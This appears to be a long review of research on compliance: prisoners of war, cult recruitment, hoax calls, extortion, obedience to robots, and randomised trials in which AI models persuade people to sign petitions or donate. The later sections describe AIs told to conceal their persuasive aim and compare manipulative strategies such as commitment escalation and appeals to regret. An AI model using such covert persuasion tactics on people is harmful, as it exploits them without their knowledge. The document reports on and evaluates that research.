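Julius Segal's research team found a similar pattern when it classified 3,323 returning Army prisoners. It classed 15% as "participators", whom the Army had recommended for court martial or dishonourable discharge, and 5% as active resisters. The other 80% had avoided drawing attention to themselves. Promises of reward had influenced 92% of the participators but only 10% of the resisters, and over three quarters of the participators had experienced little or no abuse. The captors had no reason to beat men who were already cooperating, so this doesn't show that abuse was ineffective.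 The participators also came home healthier than the resisters. If cooperation helped men survive, cooperators made up a larger share of the returning prisoners than of all those captured.

Refusing to go home required the greatest sacrifice of any act on the list, but even this isn't a reliable measure of conversion. According to Korean War Online's *Korean Service*, 23 Americans refused at first and two changed their minds. The committee believed that few of the remaining 21 were sincere converts, and some had good reason to fear returning because they had informed on fellow prisoners. Among prisoners held by the other side, 14,704 Chinese and 7,900 Koreans refused repatriation. Schein noted that the Chinese Communists had built their army partly from captured and defecting Nationalists, so many of these men may never have wanted to live under Communist rule.

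Public claims at the time often lumped these different acts together. *Brainwashing in Korea*, a 1957 news report, repeated an Air Force surgeon's claim that about 70% of the captured Americans had become traitors. Other officials said one in three had collaborated. Biderman replied in a later book that most of this collaboration was trivial or unavoidable, as when prisoners could write home only on paper printed with doves of peace. He also found, according to Time's *Collaboration in Korea*, that some of the serious collaborators had been among the most stubborn resisters and had drawn more punishment than they could take.

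### Recruitment to the Unification Church

A high-control group closely regulates its members' contacts, information and daily conduct, but it usually has to recruit people who are free to leave. Two researchers measured how often the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Korea in 1954, succeeded in recruiting such people. In the 1970s the church invited young people to weekend workshops, where members never left guests alone and complimented them profusely. The sociologist Eileen Barker recalled a member in Liverpool telling her that she had a beautiful nose, according to a review of her book in The Spectator (1984).

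The psychiatrist Marc Galanter tested guests at American workshops as they went through a 21-day programme. In *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), he reported that 71% left after the first two days. Barker, in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), followed about 1,000 people who had attended workshops in the London area in 1979.

| Stage | Galanter's guests | Barker's guests |
|---|---|---|
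| Attended a first workshop | 100% | 100% |
| Continued after two days | 29% | – |
| Joined | 9% | 8–10%, for more than a week |
| Still members two years later | – | About 4% |

Barker's column gives a range because accounts of her results differ. On either figure, at least half of those who joined had left within two years. Among everyone who ever visited one of the movement's centres, fewer than 1 in 200 were still members two years later, according to a passage quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie*.

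Barker depended on the movement for access. Barker (2011) later described how it gave her access after a member complained that a sociologist due to give a conference paper on the church knew it only through the media and a disaffected former member. But the study's sponsor, according to the survey database BRIN, was a public funder, the Social Science Research Council, and the results were unflattering to the movement's recruiters.

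Galanter found that, among people who stayed past the first weekend, those who joined the church accepted its beliefs no more than those who dropped out later, and felt no closer to the group. But they had weaker ties to people outside it, which seems to have mattered more than whether they were convinced. In the petition trials described earlier, too, changing someone's opinion was a poor guide to whether they would act.

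Neither researcher had a control group, and not every departure or delay was the guest's choice. Barker noted that some parents paid to have their adult children extracted from the movement, which lowered retention. One guest who wanted to leave a seven-day workshop recalled that members failed to call a promised taxi and then "lost" the guest's backpack, which reappeared after a threat to sue.

### The dispute over brainwashing

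The word "brainwashing" comes from a Chinese phrase, *hsi nao*, and entered English during the Korean War. Many people took it to mean a technique that nobody could resist. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton gave a more careful account after interviewing 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese intellectuals who had gone through thought reform, the Chinese programme of confession and political re-education. All 40 had confessed, including a priest who had promised himself that he wouldn't and held out for two weeks.

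A confession rate of 100% is weak evidence of what these people believed. According to the CIA's *Review Coercive Persuasion*, a prisoner could hardly avoid producing some kind of confession, but scholars disagreed about how far he came to accept it against his will. Lifton also interviewed his subjects after they had left China, so he would have missed anyone thought reform had persuaded to stay.

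Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist, argued that some religious groups used similar methods without imprisoning people. In the 1980s she chaired an American Psychological Association (APA) task force, which drafted the *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion and Control* (Singer, 1986). The responsible board seemed fairly happy with the draft at first. Dorothy Thomas told the task force in *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986* (Thomas, 1986) that most board members thought it was a good report, though some had mixed feelings about its narrow scope.

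The board then sent the draft to reviewers. In May 1987 the American Psychological Association (1987) told the task force it was "unable to accept the report", which it said lacked scientific rigour. It also said it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue. Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe later sued the association and others over the affair.

Both sides have overstated what the APA board's decision meant. *Mind Control in New Religious Movements*, a reply by critics of cults, quotes the research centre CESNUR as saying that psychologists and sociologists of religion almost unanimously reject brainwashing theories, with the APA's memo as evidence. The critics answered that the board had rejected one report and had not ruled on the theory. They were right about the memo, but the board took no position, which doesn't support the theory either.

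The attrition figures are better evidence than the memo. About nine in ten guests never joined, which rules out an irresistible technique, at least one that works in a weekend. Even among the few captured airmen in Korea who went through the full interrogation process, which was much harsher, none behaved entirely as the interrogators wanted.

Barker and other sociologists treated the low success rate as evidence that those who joined had made a choice, but a method could fail on 96 people in 100 and still overwhelm the judgement of the other four, particularly if they were lonely or recruiters had lied to them. Galanter found that recruiters in the San Francisco area generally hid who they were, and his discussions with members suggested that deception brought in about half of new recruits nationally in the early 1970s.

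Critics of the movement also argued that 4% was a remarkable success. By their estimate, only about 1% of people at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies came forward at the end, and those people went home to the kind of jobs and families that the Moonies gave up. But Barker's guests had already agreed to spend a weekend with the movement, so they were probably more interested than a typical rally crowd. To measure the workshops' effect, a researcher would have had to turn away some willing guests at random and see how many joined anyway.

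In *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (1984), the anthropologist Geri-Ann Galanti describes going undercover to a three-day workshop where she expected to see brainwashing. She found none, but the members' ordinary friendliness influenced her more than she had expected. Her account fits the figures better than either extreme. The workshops' social pressure seems to have worked on a small minority, and most guests escaped it by leaving.

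### Hoax calls from a supposed police officer

In 2004 an assistant manager at a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, took a call from a man who said he was a police officer but was at a pay phone in Florida, more than 600 miles away. He told her that a young employee had stolen money from a customer. On his instructions she strip-searched the employee, and her boyfriend later sexually assaulted the young woman while the caller was on the line.

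The Kentucky Court of Appeals said in *McDonald's Corp. v. Ogborn* (2009) that the caller had succeeded with such calls more than thirty times between 1994 and 2004 at McDonald's restaurants alone. Detectives told the television station WHAS11 of at least 70 searches in as many as 30 states.

These totals count successes, and nobody recorded the refusals. *Strip search hoax*, a post on the legal blog Overlawyered, described a caller who rang dozens of restaurants until someone believed him. If he made 100 calls to get 70 searches, 70% of managers complied, but if he made 2,000, only 3.5% did. Romance-baiting fraud has the same problem, because people who ignore the first message rarely report it. The cases prove that some people will do terrible things when a caller tells them to, but not that most people would. In Milgram's experiments, fewer than a quarter of participants continued to the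 highest shock when the experimenter gave his orders by phone.

Unlike Milgram's volunteers, the managers also thought they had something to lose by refusing. In the Deseret News' *Restaurant falls for strip search prank* (2003), police said that staff complied because the caller threatened them with arrest. A Wendy's spokesman said in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Strip-search hoax creates headaches for restaurants* that employees at four of its restaurants thought they were following direct police orders. For someone who believed the caller, this was coercion as well as obedience. Prosecutors still charged some of the managers, according to the Associated Press' *Hoax involving strip-search calls crosses country*.

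### Paying extortionists

Extortion gives a more direct measure of compliance with threats. The most regular figures cover ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's files, or threaten to publish stolen ones, and demand money. These figures come from companies that sell security or tracing services and count decisions by organisations.

*State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by one such company, Sophos, found that 48% of victims whose files the criminals had encrypted paid the ransom. The rate ranged from 32% in retail to 72% in state and local government. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that a much lower share, 15%, paid among clients who faced only the threat of publication. These victims can still use their files, and paying gets them only a criminal's promise not to publish.

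Sources also disagree about the trend. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that the tracing company Chainalysis puts the payment rate at 78.9% in 2022 and 28.8% in 2025. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025* reports that Coveware's rate across all kinds of attack had fallen to 23% by late 2025. But Sophos's rate of 48% is close to its four-year average, even though the share of victims who restored their files from backups rose by 12 percentage points in a year, to 66%. The rates probably differ partly because they cover different victims. Coveware's clients have hired specialists to help them respond, and Sophos's rate excludes attacks that failed to encrypt anything.

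*Firearms and Extortions in Mexico, 2012 to 2021* used victim surveys to compare armed and unarmed threats against individuals. Offenders showed a gun in 40% of the 2,619 extortions in the analysis, and victims were more likely to comply in those cases. They were also less likely to go to the police, mainly because they feared reprisals. Mexican households suffered an estimated 4.9 million extortions in 2021 and reported about 246,000 (5%), according to the Observatorio Nacional Ciudadano, a Mexican crime-monitoring group. Police files would therefore be a poor source for a compliance rate, because the unreported cases probably include a disproportionate number of the victims who paid at gunpoint.

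## Experiments in which a robot or automated supervisor gives orders

A machine has no rank of its own, and a laboratory robot usually can't threaten anyone, so its authority must come from its apparent expertise or from the people who put it in charge. Researchers have tested the strength of this authority by putting machines in the role of experimenter or manager. In most of these experiments, people obeyed machines about as much as they obeyed humans, or less. In staged emergencies, though, most people followed a robot even when it led them away from the nearest exit.

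In the older experiments, either the robot followed a script or a hidden researcher controlled it, so those experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They show how people respond to what looks like a machine in charge. Current AI systems can also generate their own replies to objections, which may make them harder to refuse.

### Tedious tasks

In *Placing robots in positions of authority* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues had people rename computer files by hand, changing "jpg" to "png". The first batch had 10 files and later ones had 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, but nobody told the participants how many batches to expect. Some took instructions from a person in a lab coat and others from Nao, a small humanoid robot. When participants wanted to stop, the person or robot urged them on with prods modelled on Milgram's. The session lasted at most 80 minutes, and participants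 who had not quit by then counted as obedient.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, 86% of participants obeyed the person and 46% obeyed the robot. These percentages match 12 out of 14 people and 6 out of 13. With groups that small, the 95% confidence interval for the 40-point gap runs from about 4 to 65 points. The person probably had more authority than the robot, but how much more is very unclear.

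The table compares this result with other experiments that gave a machine and a person the same job.

| Task | Machine in charge | Person in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming files (2013) | 46% obeyed | 86% obeyed |
| Tedious task (2025) | 63% obeyed | 75% obeyed |
| Searching radar images, civilians | Under 10 minutes | 21.5 minutes |
| Searching radar images, military cadets | 8 to 11 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
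| Up to 18 embarrassing tasks | About 45% did all | About 45% did all |
| Giving ten electric shocks | 90% gave all | 90% gave all |

The radar figures come from Kerstin Haring and colleagues, who asked people to find hostile targets in blurry images and timed how long they continued after a coach urged them not to stop. Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to a human supervisor or a humanoid robot called Pepper. Those supervised by the robot also worked more slowly and less effectively. The gap in obedience was only 12 points, but this is weak evidence that robots have gained authority since 2013. A study needs about 230 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gap that size, and the 2013 estimate was very imprecise.

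The lower obedience to robots in the first four rows fits the idea that people obey partly to avoid an awkward confrontation. The results for the embarrassing tasks, which included galloping like a horse and putting a condom on a banana, may fit it too. Tanja Schneeberger and colleagues compared an animated character with a person on a video call, so neither instructor was in the room.

Participants in the file-renaming experiment argued with the robot, assumed it was malfunctioning, or treated a person as the real authority behind it. This makes the 46% harder to interpret, since anyone who kept renaming files because the university's researchers wanted it done was obeying an unseen human rather than the robot.

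The same laboratory later tested other machines. In *Please continue, we need more data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) found that about half the participants kept working for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. The rate was 38% for a disc-shaped robot and 50% for a machine that looked like a computer server. If the 32 people who worked for these two machines were split evenly, the difference was two people. The researchers found no effect of the machine's body or of whether it seemed to act on its own, and suggested that its perceived authority might matter more.

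Giving a robot formal power does not necessarily make people more likely to comply with it. Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat had a Nao robot try to change people's answers in tests of attention and memory, either as a peer or as an authority that controlled rewards and penalties. People complied more often when the robot acted as a peer.

Outside the laboratory, participants have no experimenter to please. In *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, Agrawal and Williams stationed a robot at the exit of a building, where it gave people instructions using various tones of voice and gestures. About 60% complied, although nobody had told them the robot had any authority. Those who complied found it less aggressive than those who refused, but having just obeyed it may have made them judge it more kindly.

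### A robot in Milgram's procedure

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) had a robot play the experimenter who orders the shocks. They used the shortened procedure with ten switches and tested 40 people, half under a robot and half under a professor.

Whether a professor or a robot gave the orders, 18 of 20 participants (90%) pressed every switch. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that the two participants who disobeyed the professor refused at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who disobeyed the robot both refused at the eighth.

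The identical rates are limited evidence that the robot had as much authority as the professor. The confidence interval for the difference extends about 21 percentage points in either direction. The experiment also stopped at the tenth switch, which about 90% of people reach in other Polish experiments with a human in charge, so a robot with much less authority than a professor might still get nearly everyone that far.

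The experiment shows that people will press the switches without a human giving the orders. But a university was running the experiment, and participants who assumed the university would not let a robot hurt anyone could have obeyed the robot without trusting it.

### Unethical instructions from an AI manager

Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) ran four experiments, with 1,701 people in total, on how people respond to unethical instructions from AI and human supervisors.

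The 491 participants in the first experiment's final sample each played a human resources officer at a company in financial trouble. They had to recommend a pay cut of up to $5,000 for Jamie Williams, an assistant with a two-year-old child and a salary of $38,500. After their first recommendation, either an AI or a human supervisor told them to cut the salary by $4,151, on the grounds that a single parent would probably miss more work. Participants then made a final recommendation. They knew the supervisor would evaluate their performance and influence their pay and promotion.

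Across the experiments, people followed the AI's instruction less than the human's. The outcome in the first experiment was a sum of money, so it is closer to a weight of advice than to a compliance rate. Jamie and the job at risk were fictional, but the fourth experiment found the same pattern when participants had money at stake.

Lanz and colleagues' analysis linked the result to how much of a mind participants thought the supervisor had, meaning its capacity to feel and to plan. This fits the idea that people find it easier to refuse something whose feelings they cannot hurt, but participants may also have doubted that a machine could understand a parent's circumstances. Earlier research gave some reason to expect the opposite result. It had found that people are less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm is responsible, apparently because they don't think it is prejudiced, so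 participants might have seen an AI's instruction to penalise a single parent as a neutral calculation.

Participants' age and their general tendency to comply without dissent also affected how they responded, so an average difference between human and AI supervisors doesn't mean every employee would resist the AI more.

### Following a robot during a fire alarm

In an experiment published by Paul Robinette and colleagues in 2016, a robot led volunteers to a conference room at Georgia Tech. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), the volunteers were mostly college students, and the robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. Half the volunteers in the main experiment had watched it navigate badly on the way. While they were in the room, smoke filled the hallway and an alarm went off. The robot, which the researchers controlled,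 according to The Daily Dot, directed them towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through.

All 26 participants in the published analysis followed the robot. But Ubergizmo (2016) reports that the researchers started with 30 people, excluded two for unrelated reasons, and left out two more who had stayed in the room instead of following the robot. If those two are counted, 26 of 28 people (93%) followed it.

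The researchers had expected the robot's earlier mistakes to put people off. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, in small follow-up tests they could stop people from following it only by having it make mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some people went where it pointed, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

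Nearly everyone in the main experiment followed the robot. But the experiment did not include a group with no robot or a group with a human guide, so it can't show how many people would have gone the same way on their own, or how many would have followed a security guard who had just got lost.

### The UC Merced experiment

A virtual-reality experiment led by the University of California, Merced, and reported in December 2026, included the missing comparison without a guide. In *Computers in Human Behavior*, the researchers described how about 300 students responded to a simulated fire or shooting. The Korean news report *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026) gives the main results.

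| What guided the student | Went towards the danger |
|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 69% |
| Robot that looked less human | 49% |
| Both working robots combined | 59% |
| Robot that switched itself off | 0% |

In a simulated fire or shooting, a robot announced an emergency and told students to follow it, and 59% went past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire. The robot had already lost its way twice and admitted its mistakes. The simulation began in a copy of the real laboratory. In the fire, a device around the student's neck released the smell of smoke while a heater blew warm air. In the shooting, students heard screams and breaking glass.

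*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's earlier version of the design, which included only the shooting. Before the shooting, students toured another building, where the robot encouraged them to wander off and told them they could use any visible exit. During the shooting, they saw other characters escape through nearby exits, and a large whiteboard offered a place to hide. In the comparison condition, the robot said that there was an emergency and that it would power down.

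When the robot switched itself off, every student escaped or hid. The working robots' instructions therefore raised the share of students who went towards danger by about 59 percentage points, close to the 60 points that the experimenter's orders added in Milgram's research. The acts are very different, though, because walking towards a simulated fire doesn't hurt anyone.

The robot's appearance made a difference of 20 percentage points. If about 100 students met each robot, the confidence interval for that difference is roughly 7 to 33 points. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found a smaller effect. Participants had simulated control of an armed drone and decided whether targets were enemies or civilians. They trusted the most humanlike robot only modestly more than the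 least humanlike, and whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference. About two thirds changed their decisions when a robot disagreed with them, according to UC Merced's *Study*, although the robot's advice was random and they knew it could be wrong.

### Why people followed

The obvious explanation is that people trusted the robot. In Robinette's experiment, the students may have assumed that a machine labelled as an emergency guide had better information about the building than they did. Mistakes during the emergency put some people off following it. This supports the explanation, because someone who followed only to please the experimenters would have had little reason to stop. In the Merced experiment, students who liked the robot more were more likely to follow it. But the follow-up tests were small, and people may like a robot for reasons unrelated to its competence.

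Participants' own explanations don't establish why they complied. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) point out that people in these experiments typically agree, when asked, that they complied because they trusted the system. But trust is a respectable reason to give, and some people may agree to it without knowing why they acted.

Time pressure could also make people more likely to follow the robot, since someone in a smoky corridor has little time to reconsider. The Georgia Tech Research Institute said that the robot might have become an authority figure whom people were more likely to trust in a hurry. In the team's earlier simulations without an emergency, people had not trusted a robot that made mistakes, but those tests took place on a computer, so both the setting and the urgency differed. Researchers could isolate the effect of time pressure by using the same robot and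 building and randomly varying how quickly the fire spreads.

A lack of alternatives doesn't seem to explain the Merced result well. The students whose robot had switched off found somewhere safe without help, so the exits and hiding places were usable. Robinette's participants also had another way out, but there was no comparison group, so it is hard to know how many noticed it under stress.

Evacuees can also follow other people instead of the robot. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that in earlier simulations by the same researchers, people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), people became more likely to follow a robot when it explained directions that conflicted with the crowd's movement. Experiments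 with a lone evacuee may therefore overstate how many people would follow a robot out of a busy building if it didn't explain its directions.

Participants may have complied because they trusted the experimenters to keep them safe, and this explanation is the hardest to rule out. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) notes that a convincing sham emergency might make people panic and hurt themselves, while an unconvincing one produces doubtful data. Virtual reality removes most of the physical risk, but participants know that the simulated fire can't burn them.

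The students who fled when the robot switched off show that participants were willing to treat the danger as real, or at least to act as if it were. This rules out that students wandered into the fire as a joke or out of curiosity. But students who were playing along might also have run for the exit when left alone and followed the guide when there was one, because that seemed to be what they were supposed to do. The reminders that they could go anywhere make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

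In the preregistered *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, people's choice of exit and their trust in the robot were similar in virtual reality and in a physical building. This is good evidence that the headset itself doesn't distort behaviour much. But the alarm in the physical building was also part of an experiment, so participants in both settings could have trusted the researchers to protect them.

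One way to test this explanation is to give mistakes unpleasant consequences. In 2023, the Merced team was working on a full-body suit that uses electrical stimulation to make simulated injuries hurt. If far fewer people followed the robot when they expected pain, that would suggest many had followed it because they felt safe. If the rate barely changed, trust in the robot would be a more plausible explanation.

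The difference between the two Merced robots is easier to interpret, because both groups of students were in the same simulation and had the same reasons to trust the experimenters. Something about the robots themselves must explain the gap. Students may have put more trust in directions from the robot with a face, or they may have found it ruder to walk away from it. Repeating the experiment with a human guide who made the same two mistakes and then gave the same instructions would show whether people follow robots unusually readily or follow anyone who sounds sure of the way out.

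## Trials in which an AI asks people to sign, give or invest

The robots in the experiments above had only a few lines to say. In three newer sets of randomised trials, AI models wrote their own arguments, replied to people's objections and urged them to act. After about seven minutes with a persuasive AI, 13 to 20 more people in every 100 signed a petition than after a neutral chat. In another trial, an AI raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did. The effects were smaller when the control group had read arguments for the same side. In trials about health supplements, the AI had no detectable effect on what people did.

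### Signing petitions

Hackenburg and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ran two petition studies with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. Each study used eight real petitions, including calls to protect trees, end the suffering of mother pigs and let asylum seekers work. An AI tried to persuade each participant to sign one of the petitions and was instructed not to reveal this aim. A signature counted only if the person completed it on a separate website.

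The persuasive chat raised signing by 12.8 percentage points over a neutral chat in the first study (September 2025) and by 19.7 points in the second (March 2026). About 21% of people signed without persuasion and 40% with it, according to *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). These rates fit the second study. If the persuasive chat put nobody off signing, then out of every 100 people who had it, about 21 would have signed anyway, 19 or 20 signed because of it, and 60 did not sign.

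Better persuasion strategies probably don't account for the whole increase between the two studies. Both studies tested one set of instructions that told the AI to supply facts about the issue, and the effect of those instructions rose from about 12 points to about 16. Newer models, different petitions or chance could have contributed.

The researchers also measured several acts that involved money or effort.

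| Act | Effect of the persuasive chat |
|---|---|
| Signing the petition (first study) | +12.8 points |
| Signing the petition (second study) | +19.7 points |
| Leaving money raised in the study with the petition's sponsor instead of switching charity | +11.3 points |
| Choosing the sponsor to receive 25p from the researchers | +6.1 points |
| Giving from one's own bonus | +8p on average |
| Clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money | +2.3 clicks |

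People gave more readily when it cost them nothing. The extra 8p they gave was small compared with their bonuses of 50p to £4, and the increase was only 12p among people with a bonus of £2 or £4. The effect on clicking was no longer statistically significant without the petition about child poverty.

Participants may have signed partly to please the researchers, since a chat praising a petition is a strong hint about what the researchers want. That would inflate the effect, because people who chatted about something neutral got no such hint. But participants had to give their real names and agree to emails from a campaign group, and few people would do that just to please a stranger running an online survey.

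A bigger problem with applying these results is that the participants were paid to listen. The rate was about £12 an hour, so the seven minutes of attention that brought in an extra 8p cost the researchers about £1.40. If a campaign messages 10,000 people and 1% are willing to chat for that long, it gains 20 signatures, at 20 extra per 100 chats. The gain could be higher, because people who volunteer for a chat about trees probably support the cause already, and the AI had most of its effect on behaviour among existing supporters.

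Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argued that turning AI's persuasive ability into real-world influence may be harder. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, went further and concluded that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world, because there is no evidence of it there. Tadepalli is right that such a powerful and widely available tool should leave traces. But outside a trial there is usually no control group, so 20 extra signatures would look like ordinary public support. The lack of evidence therefore counts more against very large effects than against modest ones.

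### Which strategies worked

In the second petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI one of eight strategies. Two relied on information, either about the issue or about what one person's action could achieve. Three others had the AI stir up emotion, ask people to imagine regretting that they had done nothing, or describe them as the sort of person who acts on their values. With "implementation intentions", the AI helped people plan when and how they would sign. With "commitment escalation", it led them from agreeing with a general value to promising a specific act, which is similar to the foot-in-the-door technique but takes place in conversation. The last let the AI choose freely from the others.

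All eight strategies increased signing. The combined strategy raised it by 23.7 points, implementation intentions by 21.2, commitment escalation by 20.6, and information about the issue by 16.2, the smallest effect. With about 1,000 people per strategy, chance could easily explain the 2.5-point gap between the top two, but is much less likely to explain the 7.5-point gap between the best and the worst.

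The study may have been a poor test of planning. Plans help people most when they have to remember to do something later, such as book a vaccination next week, but these participants could sign as soon as the chat ended. Planning might have a bigger advantage in a campaign that asks people to attend a meeting several days later.

The chatbot's manner may not matter much either. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people talked about charitable giving with one of eight chatbots, which differed in whether they sounded optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The study found no effect of overall personality on donation decisions, but with only about 45 people per chatbot, it could have missed a moderate one. People found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent, yet tended to give more after talking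 to them.

The eight strategies differed so little in their effects that most of the effect may come from something they share. One possibility is that the AI spends several minutes on the subject and keeps returning to the request. None of the strategies was a bare request, so the study didn't measure how much the arguments added. A useful extra condition would be an AI that described the petition in two sentences, asked the person to sign, and then talked about something unrelated.

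### Why changing minds did not produce more signatures

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures (see the opening section). Hackenburg and colleagues think this is because information changes people's minds but something else gets them to act.

The evidence that supplying facts makes an AI better at changing opinions is strong. In the first study, the AI changed support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations when it concentrated on facts about the issue, and by 0.07 with other instructions. Opinions moved more in conditions where people said they had learned more (the correlation was 0.87). This fits earlier research in which AISI tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 people. In that research, persuasiveness depended mainly on how many facts the AI supplied, rather than on the model's size or how much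 it tailored its messages to each person.

The instructions that nearly tripled the effect on opinions made almost no difference to signatures in the first study and came last in the second. Signing also had no clear relationship with how much people said they had learned.

The near-zero correlation between the two effects is weaker evidence than it looks. The first study had only about 430 people in each of its 15 versions, so chance could move a version's signing rate by four or five percentage points in either direction. If the true differences between versions were smaller than that, the correlation would be close to zero whatever caused people to sign. The evidence that information performed poorly is stronger, because it comes from larger groups and the same pattern appeared twice.

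The AI also shifted opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the signatures it won came mostly from people who did, meaning those who scored above 5 on a seven-point scale before the chat. Someone who already thinks that Britain should protect its trees may never have come across the petition, so an AI can win her signature without changing her mind. Someone who likes facial recognition may hear a dozen facts about wrongful arrests, move from 2 to 3 on the scale, and still not want to sign.

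Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether supporters' opinions stayed the same simply because they were already near the top of the scale, and concluded that this did not explain the pattern.

Political scientists make a similar distinction between persuading voters and mobilising them. If this distinction holds for AI, a campaign could gain thousands of signatures without any change in opinion polls, and a safety test that measures only opinions would not detect the effect.

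### AI against professional persuaders

As recently as 2025, AI and human persuaders seemed about equally effective. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a standardised difference of only 0.02 between them. But results varied a lot between studies, many of the models were old, and only one of the 12 comparisons measured behaviour.

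A newer trial, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 human canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. Each of the 2,888 participants had a text chat and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The persuasive chats typically lasted about ten minutes, and participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Claude was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve.

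Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6p per participant and the AI raised them by 21.3p. The AI almost certainly did better, since the 14.7p difference has a 95% interval of 11.3p to 18.1p.

The 14.7-point difference is in the share of the bonus that people donated. The proportion of people who gave anything was only 6 points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Most of the AI's lead came from donors giving more, by an average of 12.9p each. If compliance means making a donation of any size, the AI's advantage was less than half of what the 14.7 points suggest.

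The AI increased average donations over the control group by about three times as much as the canvassers did (21.3p against 6.6p). This is the basis for the claim that the AI was three times as effective, but it doesn't mean that the AI collected three times as much money. That would be true only if the control group had given less than a penny each on average. The ratio is also imprecise, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p.

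The canvassers might have done better face to face. In the experiment by Roghanizad and Bohns described earlier, requests made in person worked far better than emails, and a text chat doesn't convey a smile or an awkward pause. The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which stopped canvassers from pasting in prepared answers. The trial shows that the AI was better at raising money in typed conversations between strangers, but nobody has shown that it would do better than the same canvassers working in person.

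The stakes were also low. People find it easier to give away part of a pound they received a few minutes earlier than to set up a monthly payment, and an AI that persuades them to give 15p more will not necessarily persuade them to give an extra £15.

#### Speed and length

The same team had run three studies of opinion change, in which people debated UK policies with an AI or with one of several kinds of human opponent. One kind was expert debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and included four world champions. The table shows how much further the AI moved opinions than the humans did, on a 100-point scale.

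| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters against a slowed-down AI | 0.0 |

The coaching gave the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims, but any gain in persuasiveness was too small to detect.

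Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages was more effective. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6), so it might still have had a small advantage or disadvantage.

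The limit also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The simplest explanation is that the AI was more persuasive because it made more claims in the time available, whether or not they were true.

The same explanation may not apply to the donations, because the researchers did not slow down the AI in that trial. In the petition trials, facts about the issue changed opinions without winning extra signatures, so the AI may have outperformed the canvassers for some other reason. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms that the researchers asked about, with the largest gap for helping them plan how to give. These ratings don't settle the question, because people who have just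 been persuaded to give away 60p may rate everything about the conversation highly.

#### How long the effects lasted

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

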